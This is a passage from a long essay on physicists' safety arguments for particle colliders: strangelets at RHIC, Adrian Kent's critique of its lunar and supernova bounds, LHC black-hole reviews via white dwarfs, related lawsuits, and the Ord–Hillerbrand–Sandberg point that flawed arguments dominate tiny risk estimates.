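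Theory was most specific about whether a collision could make a strangelet. Busza and his co-authors used two models based on data from an older, less energetic Brookhaven accelerator. One predicted a strangelet of about 20 particles in every 10<sup>43</sup> collisions, and the other predicted one in every 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The models disagree so badly that neither deserves much trust as an estimate. But RHIC's planned ten-year programme came to only 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions, and even under the more worrying model it would have needed 10<sup>16</sup> times as many to expect one strangelet. Both models also predicted fewer strangelets at higher energies. In one speculative process that might have worked better at RHIC's energy, the hot matter would cool by evaporating from its surface and leave strange quarks behind. The reviewers rejected this process because experiments at CERN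 suggested that such matter expands rapidly instead.

Two of the conditions also conflict. Stronger forces between quarks could make strange matter negatively charged, but they would also tend to break it apart. The theoretical case is therefore stronger than four separate doubts would be. Its weakness is that all four depend on the theory of quarks, which physicists trust but could not solve accurately for this kind of matter. Kent quotes the Harvard physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who wrote that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, was not enough for a disaster this complete.

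### The survival of the Moon

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly, and its soil contains iron. Busza's committee estimated that over five billion years, iron nuclei from space had struck iron nuclei in the soil about 10<sup>28</sup> times with at least the energy of the older Brookhaven accelerator. That is about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> collisions for every one planned at RHIC. So if RHIC could be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, the Moon should have made about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> of them and turned into strange matter long ago.

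This margin shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter. Many strangelets made on the Moon would break up before they could stop and grow, so the committee divided its estimate by ten million, which left 5 billion. RHIC's collisions would be far more energetic than most on the Moon, and counting only lunar collisions at RHIC's energy left 10,000 strangelets. RHIC would also use gold, which is very rare in cosmic rays, and counting only gold striking iron, at the lower energy, left 50,000. The committee wrote that each case still had "a comfortable margin of error". With both restrictions, the expected number fell to one-tenth of a strangelet, so the Moon's survival was no evidence that such collisions were safe. RHIC collides gold with gold, which is rarer still on the Moon.

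Dar, De Rújula and Heinz found a further problem, the strangelet's speed. When two cars of equal weight and speed crash head-on, the wreckage stays roughly where it is, but when a moving car hits a parked one, the wreckage slides on. A collider is like the head-on crash, so a strangelet formed in the middle of the collision might be almost at rest. On the Moon only one nucleus is moving, so a strangelet formed in the same way would plough into the soil at nearly the speed of light.

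Dar and colleagues assumed that forces about as strong as those in a nucleus would hold a strangelet together. It would then have a fair chance of surviving a collision with another nucleus only if it moved at less than about a tenth of the speed of light. So every strangelet made on the Moon might have shattered, while one from RHIC could drift out of the detector, come to rest in a magnet or a wall, and begin to grow. Most theorists expected that strangelets, if they formed at all, would come from the fast fragments of the nuclei rather than from the middle of the collision. The lunar argument would then still work, but the Moon's survival could not show whether the theorists were right.

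### The supernova bound

Dar and colleagues at CERN therefore looked for collisions in nature like those in a collider. Two cosmic rays with almost equal energy occasionally collide head-on in space, and any strangelets they made would be slow enough to survive. The theorists let *p* be the chance that one such collision makes a slow strangelet.

- Counting only very heavy nuclei at RHIC's energy or above, collisions over ten billion years would have left about 10<sup>−41</sup> × *p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
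- A star like the Sun forms from gas that once filled about 10<sup>57</sup> cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10<sup>16</sup> × *p* strangelets on average.
- A strangelet that consumed a star would release more than enough energy to look like a supernova, an exploding star.
- A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and fewer than five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again, so *p* must be below about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

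Multiplying this by RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or 2 in 100 million, on the chance of disaster over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause explosions, they would make galaxies brighter instead. In that case, the most pessimistic assumptions would give a bound 100 times weaker.

The three theorists tried to assume the worst at each step, and they acknowledged their method's limits. CERN planned similar collisions at the LHC with about 30 times the energy, and cosmic rays that energetic are much scarcer. The theorists estimated that the safety margin there was about 53,000 times smaller, which would weaken the ten-year bound to roughly one in 1,000. They advised finding better arguments before that experiment.

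They misdescribed the RHIC result. Their "extremely conservative conclusion" was that it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, the expected number of strangelets over that time is one, which means about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza's committee made a similar mistake when it described the supernova result as a factor of 10<sup>8</sup> below what safety required. A risk 10<sup>8</sup> times larger would probably have destroyed the Earth within five years. Both groups had shown that disaster was unlikely, but they wrote as if that made the experiment safe.

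### Kent's arithmetic

Kent raised these points with both groups in 2000. His main objection was that the supernova bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths, which is 2 in 100 million multiplied by the about 6 billion people then alive. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so this bound alone could not justify running it.

The Moon's survival gave a stronger bound than this if low-energy iron collisions counted as similar to RHIC's, but the stricter lunar comparisons gave weaker ones. If a certain disaster at RHIC would mean 10,000 expected strangelets on the Moon, then a one-in-10,000 chance at RHIC would mean one. The Moon would still have a 37% chance of escaping, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The committee never printed the figure of one in 10,000, but it follows from the case that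 they said left "a comfortable margin of error", and it allows 600,000 expected deaths. Kent wrote that "no sane person" would offer it as reassurance. He later guessed that the committee had been thinking of a different number, the Moon's chance of survival if RHIC were certain to cause a disaster. That chance is about *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>, or practically zero, but this excludes only a near-certain disaster.

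Some accounts give the figure as one in 5,000. Kent used it in the 2004 journal version of his paper, and Johnson, a law professor, repeated it in 2009. Johnson later tried and failed to derive it from the physicists' report, so he asked Kent about it. Kent found that he had doubled the risk by mistake and corrected the figure in 2015.

The committee answered Kent's criticism with a revised report in May 2000. In the first version, it had allowed for strangelets breaking up on the Moon but assumed that every one made at RHIC would survive. Correcting this made all the lunar bounds ten times stronger.

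| Lunar collisions treated as similar to RHIC's | Bound from first version | Bound from revised version | Most expected deaths (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | None | None | No limit |

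Busza and colleagues also removed the words "comfortable margin of error" and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable.

### What remained of the evidence

In its revised report, the committee conceded a gap in the supernova argument too. A strangelet made in space must last for millions of years to become part of a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that strangelets with lifetimes between about a millionth of a second and a million years could destroy the Earth without harming a star. The committee thanked him and Wagner, the magazine reader, for correspondence on this point. It thought such lifetimes highly contrived, since even a ten-millionth of a second was near the top of its own estimates, but it accepted that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

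The two arguments rule out a dangerous strangelet unless it has unusual properties. It would have to form only at low speed, or only when gold nuclei collide with each other, to be consistent with the Moon's survival. It would also have to decay within a certain range of times to be consistent with the survival of the stars. These requirements are in addition to the four conditions for any disaster. The evidence from nature therefore makes a disaster harder to imagine, although nobody can turn it into a trustworthy number. Kent observed that anyone who relies on a very small bound must be equally sure of every assumption behind it, and neither group had tried to show that such confidence was justified.

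The committee finally concluded that the theoretical arguments were enough without the evidence from nature. Kent called this defensible but complained that the public had heard a different argument. He was only partly right, because the committee had also said in the first version that theory alone excluded any danger. But it had presented the evidence from nature as decisive too, and Brookhaven and the press had relied heavily on that evidence. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again or publicise the changes, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original.

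Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, as Kent had done. Kent had claimed only that the bound could not exclude an average of 120 deaths from RHIC, and he said himself that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. The objection would have been valid if he had predicted those deaths. But De Rújula's own paper had offered the bound as proof of safety, so it was fair to ask how many deaths it allowed.

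Other critics focused on who had done the work. Judge Posner noted that every member of Brookhaven's committee either planned to take part in RHIC's research or wanted its results. Kapusta replies that, as far as he knows, the two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration and the two theorists had never written a paper together. He adds that physicists enjoy finding one another's mistakes. The CERN group did expose the weakness in the lunar argument. But the committee members' independence from one another did not remove their interest in RHIC, and CERN was planning a similar experiment of its own. In 2000, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero proposed appointing one team to assess the danger objectively and another to try in earnest to prove the experiment dangerous. Without being appointed to do so, Kent wrote his paper on the loopholes in the spirit of the second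 team.

### Looking back from a planet that survived

All arguments from past survival also face a selection effect. Even if some cosmic accident destroyed a typical planet every 10,000 years, anyone alive to wonder about it would be living on a planet that had escaped so far. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's long survival therefore gives a false sense of security.

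The selection effect does not weaken the supernova argument, because people on Earth would be alive to see distant stars explode. The lunar argument avoids this problem only if life on Earth could have survived the Moon's destruction.

Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, looked for evidence without this bias. For strangelets, they pointed to the other planets of the solar system, which still have their normal masses after 4.6 billion years, and to the many stars more than ten billion years old. This evidence does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. They instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier.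 They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such natural catastrophes strike a given place no more than about once in a billion years.

They then used the Brookhaven review's claim that nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator does. This gave an upper bound of one in a trillion per year on the risk from accelerators, which they called "reassuringly small".

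Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, disputed nearly every step. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so we cannot infer the rate from the Earth's age. The formation date is evidence about the rate only if a disaster could also prevent a planet from forming, which vacuum decay could do but strangelets or asteroids hardly could. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in their first version, and they rely on the Earth's date only for vacuum decay. Kent's other correction weakens the bound for accelerators more. On sufficiently cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of only 10, not 1,000, which would make the bound one in ten billion per year.

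### How small a risk is small enough

Kent also objected to the words "reassuringly small". A yearly risk of one in a trillion means at most 0.006 expected deaths a year among people now alive, and many would accept that for science. He compared this risk with British policy on burying nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million. A nuclear waste accident of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying a standard at least as strict to the death of everyone, in proportion to the number killed, would require a yearly risk well below 10<sup>−15</sup>. The supernova bound for RHIC was about two million times higher than that.

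Kent also made a rough allowance for future generations. If about ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years, its destruction would mean the loss of about 10<sup>17</sup> lives. That lowers the limit to 10<sup>−22</sup> a year. He admitted that this step was controversial, and the comparison with nuclear waste is strong enough without it.

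Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent answered that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by saying that far more die of natural causes. A better objection to his own limits is that they might rule out almost any new experiment. He accepted that they could delay or stop some interesting ones, but thought that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious start to the experiments, could have greatly lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk.

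Above all, Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone had a particular machine to defend. Researchers would then establish, well before the start date, whether the machine could meet those limits. Experts with no stake in the experiment would take part in both debates. Kent did not expect everyone to settle on one number, but even a range of carefully argued limits would have given Brookhaven's committee something to compare its results with.

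Such a limit would also have applied when the machine changed. Johnson reports that by 2016 Brookhaven had extended RHIC's run beyond the original ten years, begun colliding copper and uranium as well as gold, and made the machine capable of many times more collisions, all without a new safety assessment. Every bound from 1999 and 2000 assumed a fixed number of collisions and weakens in proportion as that number grows. When Johnson and a colleague asked about this in 2014, Brookhaven replied that the collisions so far had caused "no issue". But the CERN theorists had explained in 1999 that a dangerous strangelet might take years to have noticeable effects.

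## Evidence from dense stars: black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In 1999, physicists said that no foreseeable collider could make a black hole. In 2001, theorists argued that the LHC could, if space has more dimensions than the three we see.

Extra dimensions could make gravity far stronger at short range. In ordinary space, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the gravitational pull between them to a quarter. If there are also *n* extra dimensions, each curled up very small, gravity spreads into them too, and at distances *r* smaller than their size the pull varies as 1/*r*<sup>2+*n*</sup>. It therefore grows much faster as two particles approach each other. Two protons in the LHC collide with about the energy of two colliding mosquitoes, which is far too little to make a black hole with ordinary gravity. With extra dimensions of the right size, that energy might be enough,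 and some theorists predicted up to one black hole per second.

Some physicists hoped the collider would produce black holes. Don Lincoln of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, said in Nautilus' *Outsmarting the CERNageddon* (2013) that he would be "wiggling like a puppy" if they appeared, because they would be evidence of extra dimensions.

### Relying on evaporation

CERN's managers asked for a safety review of the LHC because people had raised questions about earlier accelerators and would probably raise them again. Six physicists wrote it, one from CERN and five from institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) found "no basis for any conceivable threat", as quoted in Physics World.

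Johnson reports that their case on black holes depended on Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off energy and shrink, and that small ones do so fastest. A black hole made at the LHC should vanish in roughly 10<sup>−27</sup> seconds, long before it could swallow anything.

Nobody has ever detected Hawking radiation, however, and in 2004 William Unruh, one of the pioneers of the theory, questioned whether it always happens. He later said that despite its "shaky derivation" the effect was "almost certainly right". But CERN's assurance that the planet was safe now depended on an untested theory that a leading expert had publicly questioned.

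### Too fast to stop

CERN's next review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), started from the cosmic-ray argument. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10<sup>17</sup> collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their working lives. The equivalent of the whole LHC programme has therefore already happened about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

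These numbers are limited evidence of safety because of the same difference in speed that weakened the lunar argument at RHIC. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would move at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no electric charge, gravity would be almost the only force acting on it. It would pass through the Earth, colliding about once on the way, and continue into space, and even the Sun could not stop it.

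Protons in the LHC collide head-on, so a black hole they made might move slowly. Most would still escape, because the quarks inside two protons rarely collide with equal energy, and anything faster than 11 kilometres per second can leave the Earth. But a few might be slow enough to stay, so the Earth's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays does not by itself show that the LHC is safe.

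### Supposing that each safeguard fails

Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist, and Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, who had co-written one of the 2001 papers, set out to close this gap. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano 2008), they worked through a series of reasons for thinking the LHC safe, each time assuming that the previous reason was wrong.

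They began with evaporation and added an argument for it that does not depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless some conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it. A black hole made from quarks has no conserved quantity that ordinary particles lack, so it should quickly decay into them.

Suppose that black holes made at the LHC would not evaporate. Most would begin with an electric charge, because the quarks that form them have one, and would lose energy to the atoms they passed, as any charged particle does. The LHC can make nothing heavier than 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays if their masses were up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop them well beyond 100 TeV. The Sun still exists, so charged black holes either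 do not form, do not last or do no harm.

A black hole might lose its charge through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles. This mechanism relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. For a black hole to be both stable and neutral, Hawking radiation would have to fail while the Schwinger mechanism still worked, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens. Ellis and colleagues add that even a neutral black hole would become positively charged as it passed through the Earth, because it would absorb heavy protons more readily than light electrons. These arguments are theoretical, and Giddings and Mangano wanted to avoid depending on untested theory, so they went on to suppose that there was a stable, neutral black hole inside the Earth.

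Its mass *M* would then grow at the rate

d*M*/d*t* = π *r*<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup> *ρ* *v*

where *r*<sub>c</sub> is the distance from which it can pull matter in, *ρ* is the density of the surrounding matter, and *v* is the speed at which the matter and the black hole move past each other. The important quantity is *r*<sub>c</sub>. To capture an atomic nucleus, the black hole has to overcome the electric forces that hold the nucleus in place, and it can do so from a distance only where the steep, extra-dimensional gravity applies. Further out, gravity returns to its ordinary, feeble strength.

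With two extra dimensions, the steep gravity could reach almost half a millimetre, across millions of atoms. With four extra dimensions, it would reach across only a small part of a single atom, so the black hole would absorb very little matter. The table gives the growth times that Giddings and Mangano found on pessimistic assumptions. It counts time as a dimension, so the familiar world has four.

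| Dimensions | Shortest time to threaten the Earth | Fate of dense stars in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 300,000 years | White dwarfs last only a few thousand years |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Much the same |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Heavy white dwarfs last less than a few hundred million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | A black hole consumes a neutron star within about 10 million years |

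The Sun will last about another five billion years, so only five or six dimensions would give the Earth anything to fear.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is a burnt-out star with roughly the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. A black hole crossing a heavy white dwarf would meet about five million times as much matter as one crossing the Earth, enough to stop it even if it was electrically neutral and moving at almost the speed of light. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays striking white dwarfs would have produced them too, and the black holes would have consumed the stars long ago. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Giddings and Mangano relied on eight that were heavy enough to stop a black hole and, according to Nautilus, old enough for the test. Like the supernova argument for RHIC, this argument has no selection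 effect.

The two physicists pessimistically assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in a star. They also assumed that cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, which make fewer black holes than protons do. Even so, their two arguments overlap. If the steep gravity extends less than about 200 ångströms (an atom is about one ångström in radius), a black hole grows too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it extends more than about 15 ångströms, old white dwarfs should not exist. Every model falls under at least one argument, and either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten without opening a gap between them. The Brookhaven committee's bounds had no comparable margin once Kent applied the stricter comparisons.

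Before turning to white dwarfs, Giddings and Mangano had each thought first of neutron stars, which are far denser. They worked on these for months before finding that the argument failed, which Mangano told Nautilus was "a huge heartbreak because we thought we were done". Nautilus attributes the failure to the star's gravity, but the paper explains that cosmic rays lose too much energy in a neutron star's magnetic field before they reach the surface.

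Giddings and Mangano recovered part of the argument by considering neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays hitting the ordinary star could make neutral black holes, which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its magnetism. If only a tenth of the cosmic rays are protons, about ten black holes of the largest mass the LHC could produce should have hit the neutron star in a typical old pair. Giddings and Mangano treated this result as additional support because it depends on the composition of the most energetic cosmic rays, which physicists did not know for certain.

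Giddings and Mangano wanted a reassuring answer, and they turned to white dwarfs when neutron stars didn't provide one. A sceptic could object to this, but they explained in print why the simple neutron star argument fails, and thinking of the white dwarf argument second doesn't make it weaker.

### How CERN reviewed the risk

CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group in 2007, and the group's report appeared in June 2008 together with the Giddings and Mangano paper. The report lists one of the group's five members, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow, although Johnson counts all five as CERN theorists. Mangano was a member, so he helped write the official review of his own work. Giddings was not a CERN employee while he worked on the paper, but he already had approval for a visiting position there.

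To assess the risk from strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use several years of results from RHIC. The particles produced in its collisions matched what would be expected from matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. A strangelet would need to be cold to hold together, so they compared making one there to producing an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in size to the iron nuclei of the lunar argument, and these had behaved in the same way as gold. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and would have fewer of the ingredients that strangelets need. This is better evidence than the theorists had in 1999, but it became available only after RHIC had run.

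The president of CERN's Council, which represents the member states, then asked the Scientific Policy Committee for a second opinion. CERN describes this committee as a group of external scientists who advise the Council. The committee chose a panel of five, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The panellists were more independent than the authors, but the committee that chose them also advises CERN on its research programme, and all five were physicists.

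In its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, CERN's Scientific Policy Committee accepts the white dwarf argument for the LHC but warns that it "would need further work" before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. The committee also says that the neutron star argument relies on unconfirmed properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos.

The conclusions nonetheless grew stronger as they moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The assessment group turned this into "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee wrote of a "safety proof". As Johnson points out, the first phrase allows for an insignificant risk, while the later ones rule out any risk at all.

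CERN also kept numbers out of the discussion. Its chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small. A colleague praised John Ellis, a member of the assessment group, for never using the word "probability" in a talk on the LHC's safety, and Ellis agreed. Johnson traces this caution to RHIC, where critics had multiplied published bounds by the world's population.

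Mangano once said at a conference in Oxford that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived was less than 10<sup>−40</sup>. This figure assumes that the underlying physics is correct, so it is not the chance of a disaster, although it is easy to confuse the two. Kent suspected the Brookhaven committee of doing so with a similar number.

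### Plaga's objection

In August 2008, shortly before the LHC started, Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist in Bonn, published a more technical challenge. He noticed that Giddings and Mangano considered black holes that evaporate at once and ones that never evaporate, but none in between. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) used a model published by the physicists Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, in which a tiny black hole radiates very weakly at first and more strongly as it grows.

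In Plaga's example, a black hole trapped in the Earth reaches about one kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. By then its radiation is pushing matter away as fast as gravity pulls it in, so it stops growing. But it keeps converting infalling matter into energy at about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, equivalent to 12 megatons of TNT every second and nearly a third of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. Inside a white dwarf, the same black hole would add only about a ten-thousandth of the heat that the star already gives off. Old white dwarfs could therefore exist even if such black holes were deadly to the Earth.

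The idea was clever because it challenged the assumption that whatever endangers the Earth must endanger a white dwarf more. The calculation behind it was much weaker. Within weeks, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* that the power of Hawking radiation depends on a black hole's radius, and that larger black holes radiate less. For the radius Plaga had assumed, about 10<sup>−5</sup> centimetres, the standard formula gives a tenth of a microwatt. Plaga had instead calculated the power from the mass, using the relation between mass and radius that holds in ordinary space. That relation would make the black hole at least 10<sup>15</sup> times smaller than he had assumed.

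Plaga's figure was too high by a factor of about 10<sup>23</sup>. It also contradicted his premise that these black holes radiate less than Hawking predicted. He kept the figure in a later revision, arguing that nobody knows how black holes of that size behave. This is true, but it does not explain why radiation he assumed was suppressed should be so much stronger. In January 2009 Casadio and Harms, with Sergio Fabi, published their own study of whether such black holes could grow. Live Science's *Stand Down* reports that they found no catastrophic growth, even though Plaga had built on Harms's model.

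Plaga's revised paper makes a second objection, which Giddings and Mangano's reply does not discuss. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that a black hole must have at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because their equations are unreliable below that level. Plaga pointed out that lighter black holes might still form, and might pass through a white dwarf more easily than the equations suggest. He was right that the proof has this limit, but he did not show that these lighter black holes would be dangerous, and nobody can calculate what they would do.

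### What outside pressure achieved

Ellis said in 2010 that there was "no scientific motivation" for the safety reviews and that their result was a "foregone conclusion", although he accepted that people had a right to expect CERN to justify its arguments. Johnson takes the remark as a sign that the research was aimed at a particular result. It also suggests that CERN would not have done the reviews without public anxiety. The reviews were worth doing, because the simple cosmic-ray argument did not cover neutral black holes and somebody had to find an argument that did.

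The outsiders deserve limited credit for the physics. Walter Wagner, the magazine reader who had asked about black holes at RHIC in 1999, had no good theory of how a collider could make one. Physicists supplied that theory two years later, and they also raised the doubts about Hawking radiation and recognised the problem of speed. Many of Giddings and Mangano's colleagues thought the pair were wasting their time, but the public's interest made a tedious question worth a year of the two theorists' work.

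### In court

In March 2008 Wagner and a colleague, Luis Sancho, were suing the US Department of Energy and others in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. The white dwarf analysis was already well under way, so their lawsuit cannot have prompted it. The federal court dismissed the case that year for lack of jurisdiction. CERN itself has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, the countries it straddles. In 2013 *Nautilus* found that courts had thrown out every such case on jurisdiction or other technicalities. *The Black Hole Case* had already concluded that no lawsuit then in sight was likely to produce a ruling on the danger itself.

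A judge who did reach that question would have had little to rely on. Almost every qualified witness either hoped to work with the LHC or had friends who did. American precedents also conflict. In 1946 an appeals court stopped a coal company from mining under a railway, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But in 1997 a judge in Hawaii weighed costs against probabilities and let NASA launch a spacecraft carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. If a court applied the first rule to a collider, any risk above zero would stop it. To apply the second, the court would need a probability, which CERN had declined to give, and a value for the benefits. Physicists generally concede that colliders bring no financial return, and Posner observed that this admission leaves critics with nothing to weigh the danger against.

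Johnson suggests that judges should examine how a safety assessment came about instead of trying to redo the physics. He would have them ask four questions:

- Could the underlying theory be defective?
- Could the scientists have made mistakes in applying it?
- Could they have been credulous or neglectful?
- Could bias or outside influence have affected them?

A judge would look at who employed the assessors, how their community treats dissent, and how many judgment calls the argument required. Johnson writes that bias cannot make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but it can influence a long chain of reasoning at many points.

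He would also compare what experts say about their own experiment with what they say about other people's risks. His main example is the particle physicist Lisa Randall, who called the danger of LHC black holes "essentially nonexistent" and was content to trust the experts on it. Yet she argued that the financial crisis happened partly because experts with conflicts of interest had ignored unlikely events. Randall admitted she did not quite know how to reconcile the two views.

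A judge can answer Johnson's questions, and they would have exposed weaknesses in CERN's procedure, such as Mangano's double role. They are less useful for deciding whether to stop an experiment. The LHC review fails several of them because its authors had careers at stake and its argument is long and technical, yet its conclusion is very probably right. Almost any assessment of a frontier experiment would fail for the same reasons. The questions are most useful for deciding whether to order another review by different people.

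Posner's proposed federal board could have commissioned such a review without waiting for somebody to sue, and unlike most judges, it could have employed its own scientists. But it would have drawn on the same small pool of physicists unless it recruited experts from adjacent fields, such as astrophysicists with no stake in colliders. An American board could have forbidden RHIC, but at CERN it could at most have blocked American participation.

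### The next collider

CERN hopes to replace the LHC with the Future Circular Collider, which could eventually reach 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's energy. In *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), WinFuture put the cost at about 16 billion euros and expected difficult negotiations over funding. The physicist Florencia Canelli wrote in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026) that construction was far from guaranteed.

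The new machine's higher energy weakens the white dwarf argument, as the policy committee had warned. Cosmic rays powerful enough to match it are rarer, and the black holes they made would move faster and be harder to stop. After a physicist raised the question at a conference, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) examined it in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. They ruled out stable charged black holes at 100 TeV. For neutral ones, they concentrated on the six-dimensional case, in which a black hole could most plausibly threaten the Earth before the Sun dies. In that case, the white dwarf argument rules out the danger if gravity becomes strong below 7.3 TeV. But the collider could make black holes if gravity becomes strong at any energy up to about 14 TeV, which "leaves some loophole" between the two energies.

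A disaster through this loophole would still require Hawking radiation to fail, and the black hole would need at least 100,000 years to grow. Sokolov and Pshirkov expected that better measurements of cosmic rays and neutrinos could close the loophole. The discovery of old, fast-spinning neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy, where cosmic rays have dense gas to hit, could also close it.

Their paper also shows that the LHC's own results have since strengthened the case for its safety. Its searches for missing energy had shown that gravity does not become strong below about 3.5 TeV. If making a black hole takes at least five times that energy, as Sokolov and Pshirkov assume, the minimum is 17.5 TeV, which is more than the LHC can reach. Johnson had complained that a full assessment of the LHC needed facts that only the LHC could supply, and the 3.5 TeV limit is one of those facts.

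CERN has already sought outside advice on the new collider's more ordinary dangers, which also deserve attention. Soon after the LHC started in 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units and released six tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The Scientific Policy Committee asked for an external risk analysis of the new collider, and CERN chose Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to do it (CERN, 2025). *FCC fire safety concept review and plan* (Rios, 2025) reports that the regulator found "no fundamental barriers" at this stage but recommended a more rigorous and continuous assessment of the risks. The regulator's reviewers included a fire specialist who had worked on the Channel Tunnel and had no stake in particle physics.

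## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

CERN's case that the LHC is safe is very probably right, but physicists had been confident in earlier safety arguments for colliders and later had to change them. In 2008 three Oxford researchers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argued in *Probing the Improbable* that when scientists calculate a very small probability of disaster, most of the risk may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

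### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

where *P*(*X* | *A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. The report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*). Its readers have to judge for themselves how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

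Ord and his co-authors suppose that both of these probabilities are one in 1,000. The total is then

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the report had been wrong rather than unlucky.

The total would still be about one in a million if the reported risk had been one in a trillion, or zero. The same correction therefore applies to Bethe's "simply impossible" and to CERN's refusal to admit any risk. It makes little difference to ordinary risks, because a reported 10% chance of disaster would still be about 10% after the correction.

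If a safety argument is wrong, its readers are left with roughly the estimate of the risk they had before reading it. So an argument with a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong can lower their estimate by a factor of about 1,000 at most, however small the risk it concludes there is.

### Theory, model and calculation

*Probing the Improbable* divides argument errors into three kinds. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model of the particular bodies involved, and a calculation. The theory and model need only be adequate for the purpose. Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, for example, but it is good enough for many predictions. The chance that the whole argument holds is

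*P*(*A*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*M* | *T*) × *P*(*C*)

where *T* and *M* mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and *C* means that the calculation is correct.

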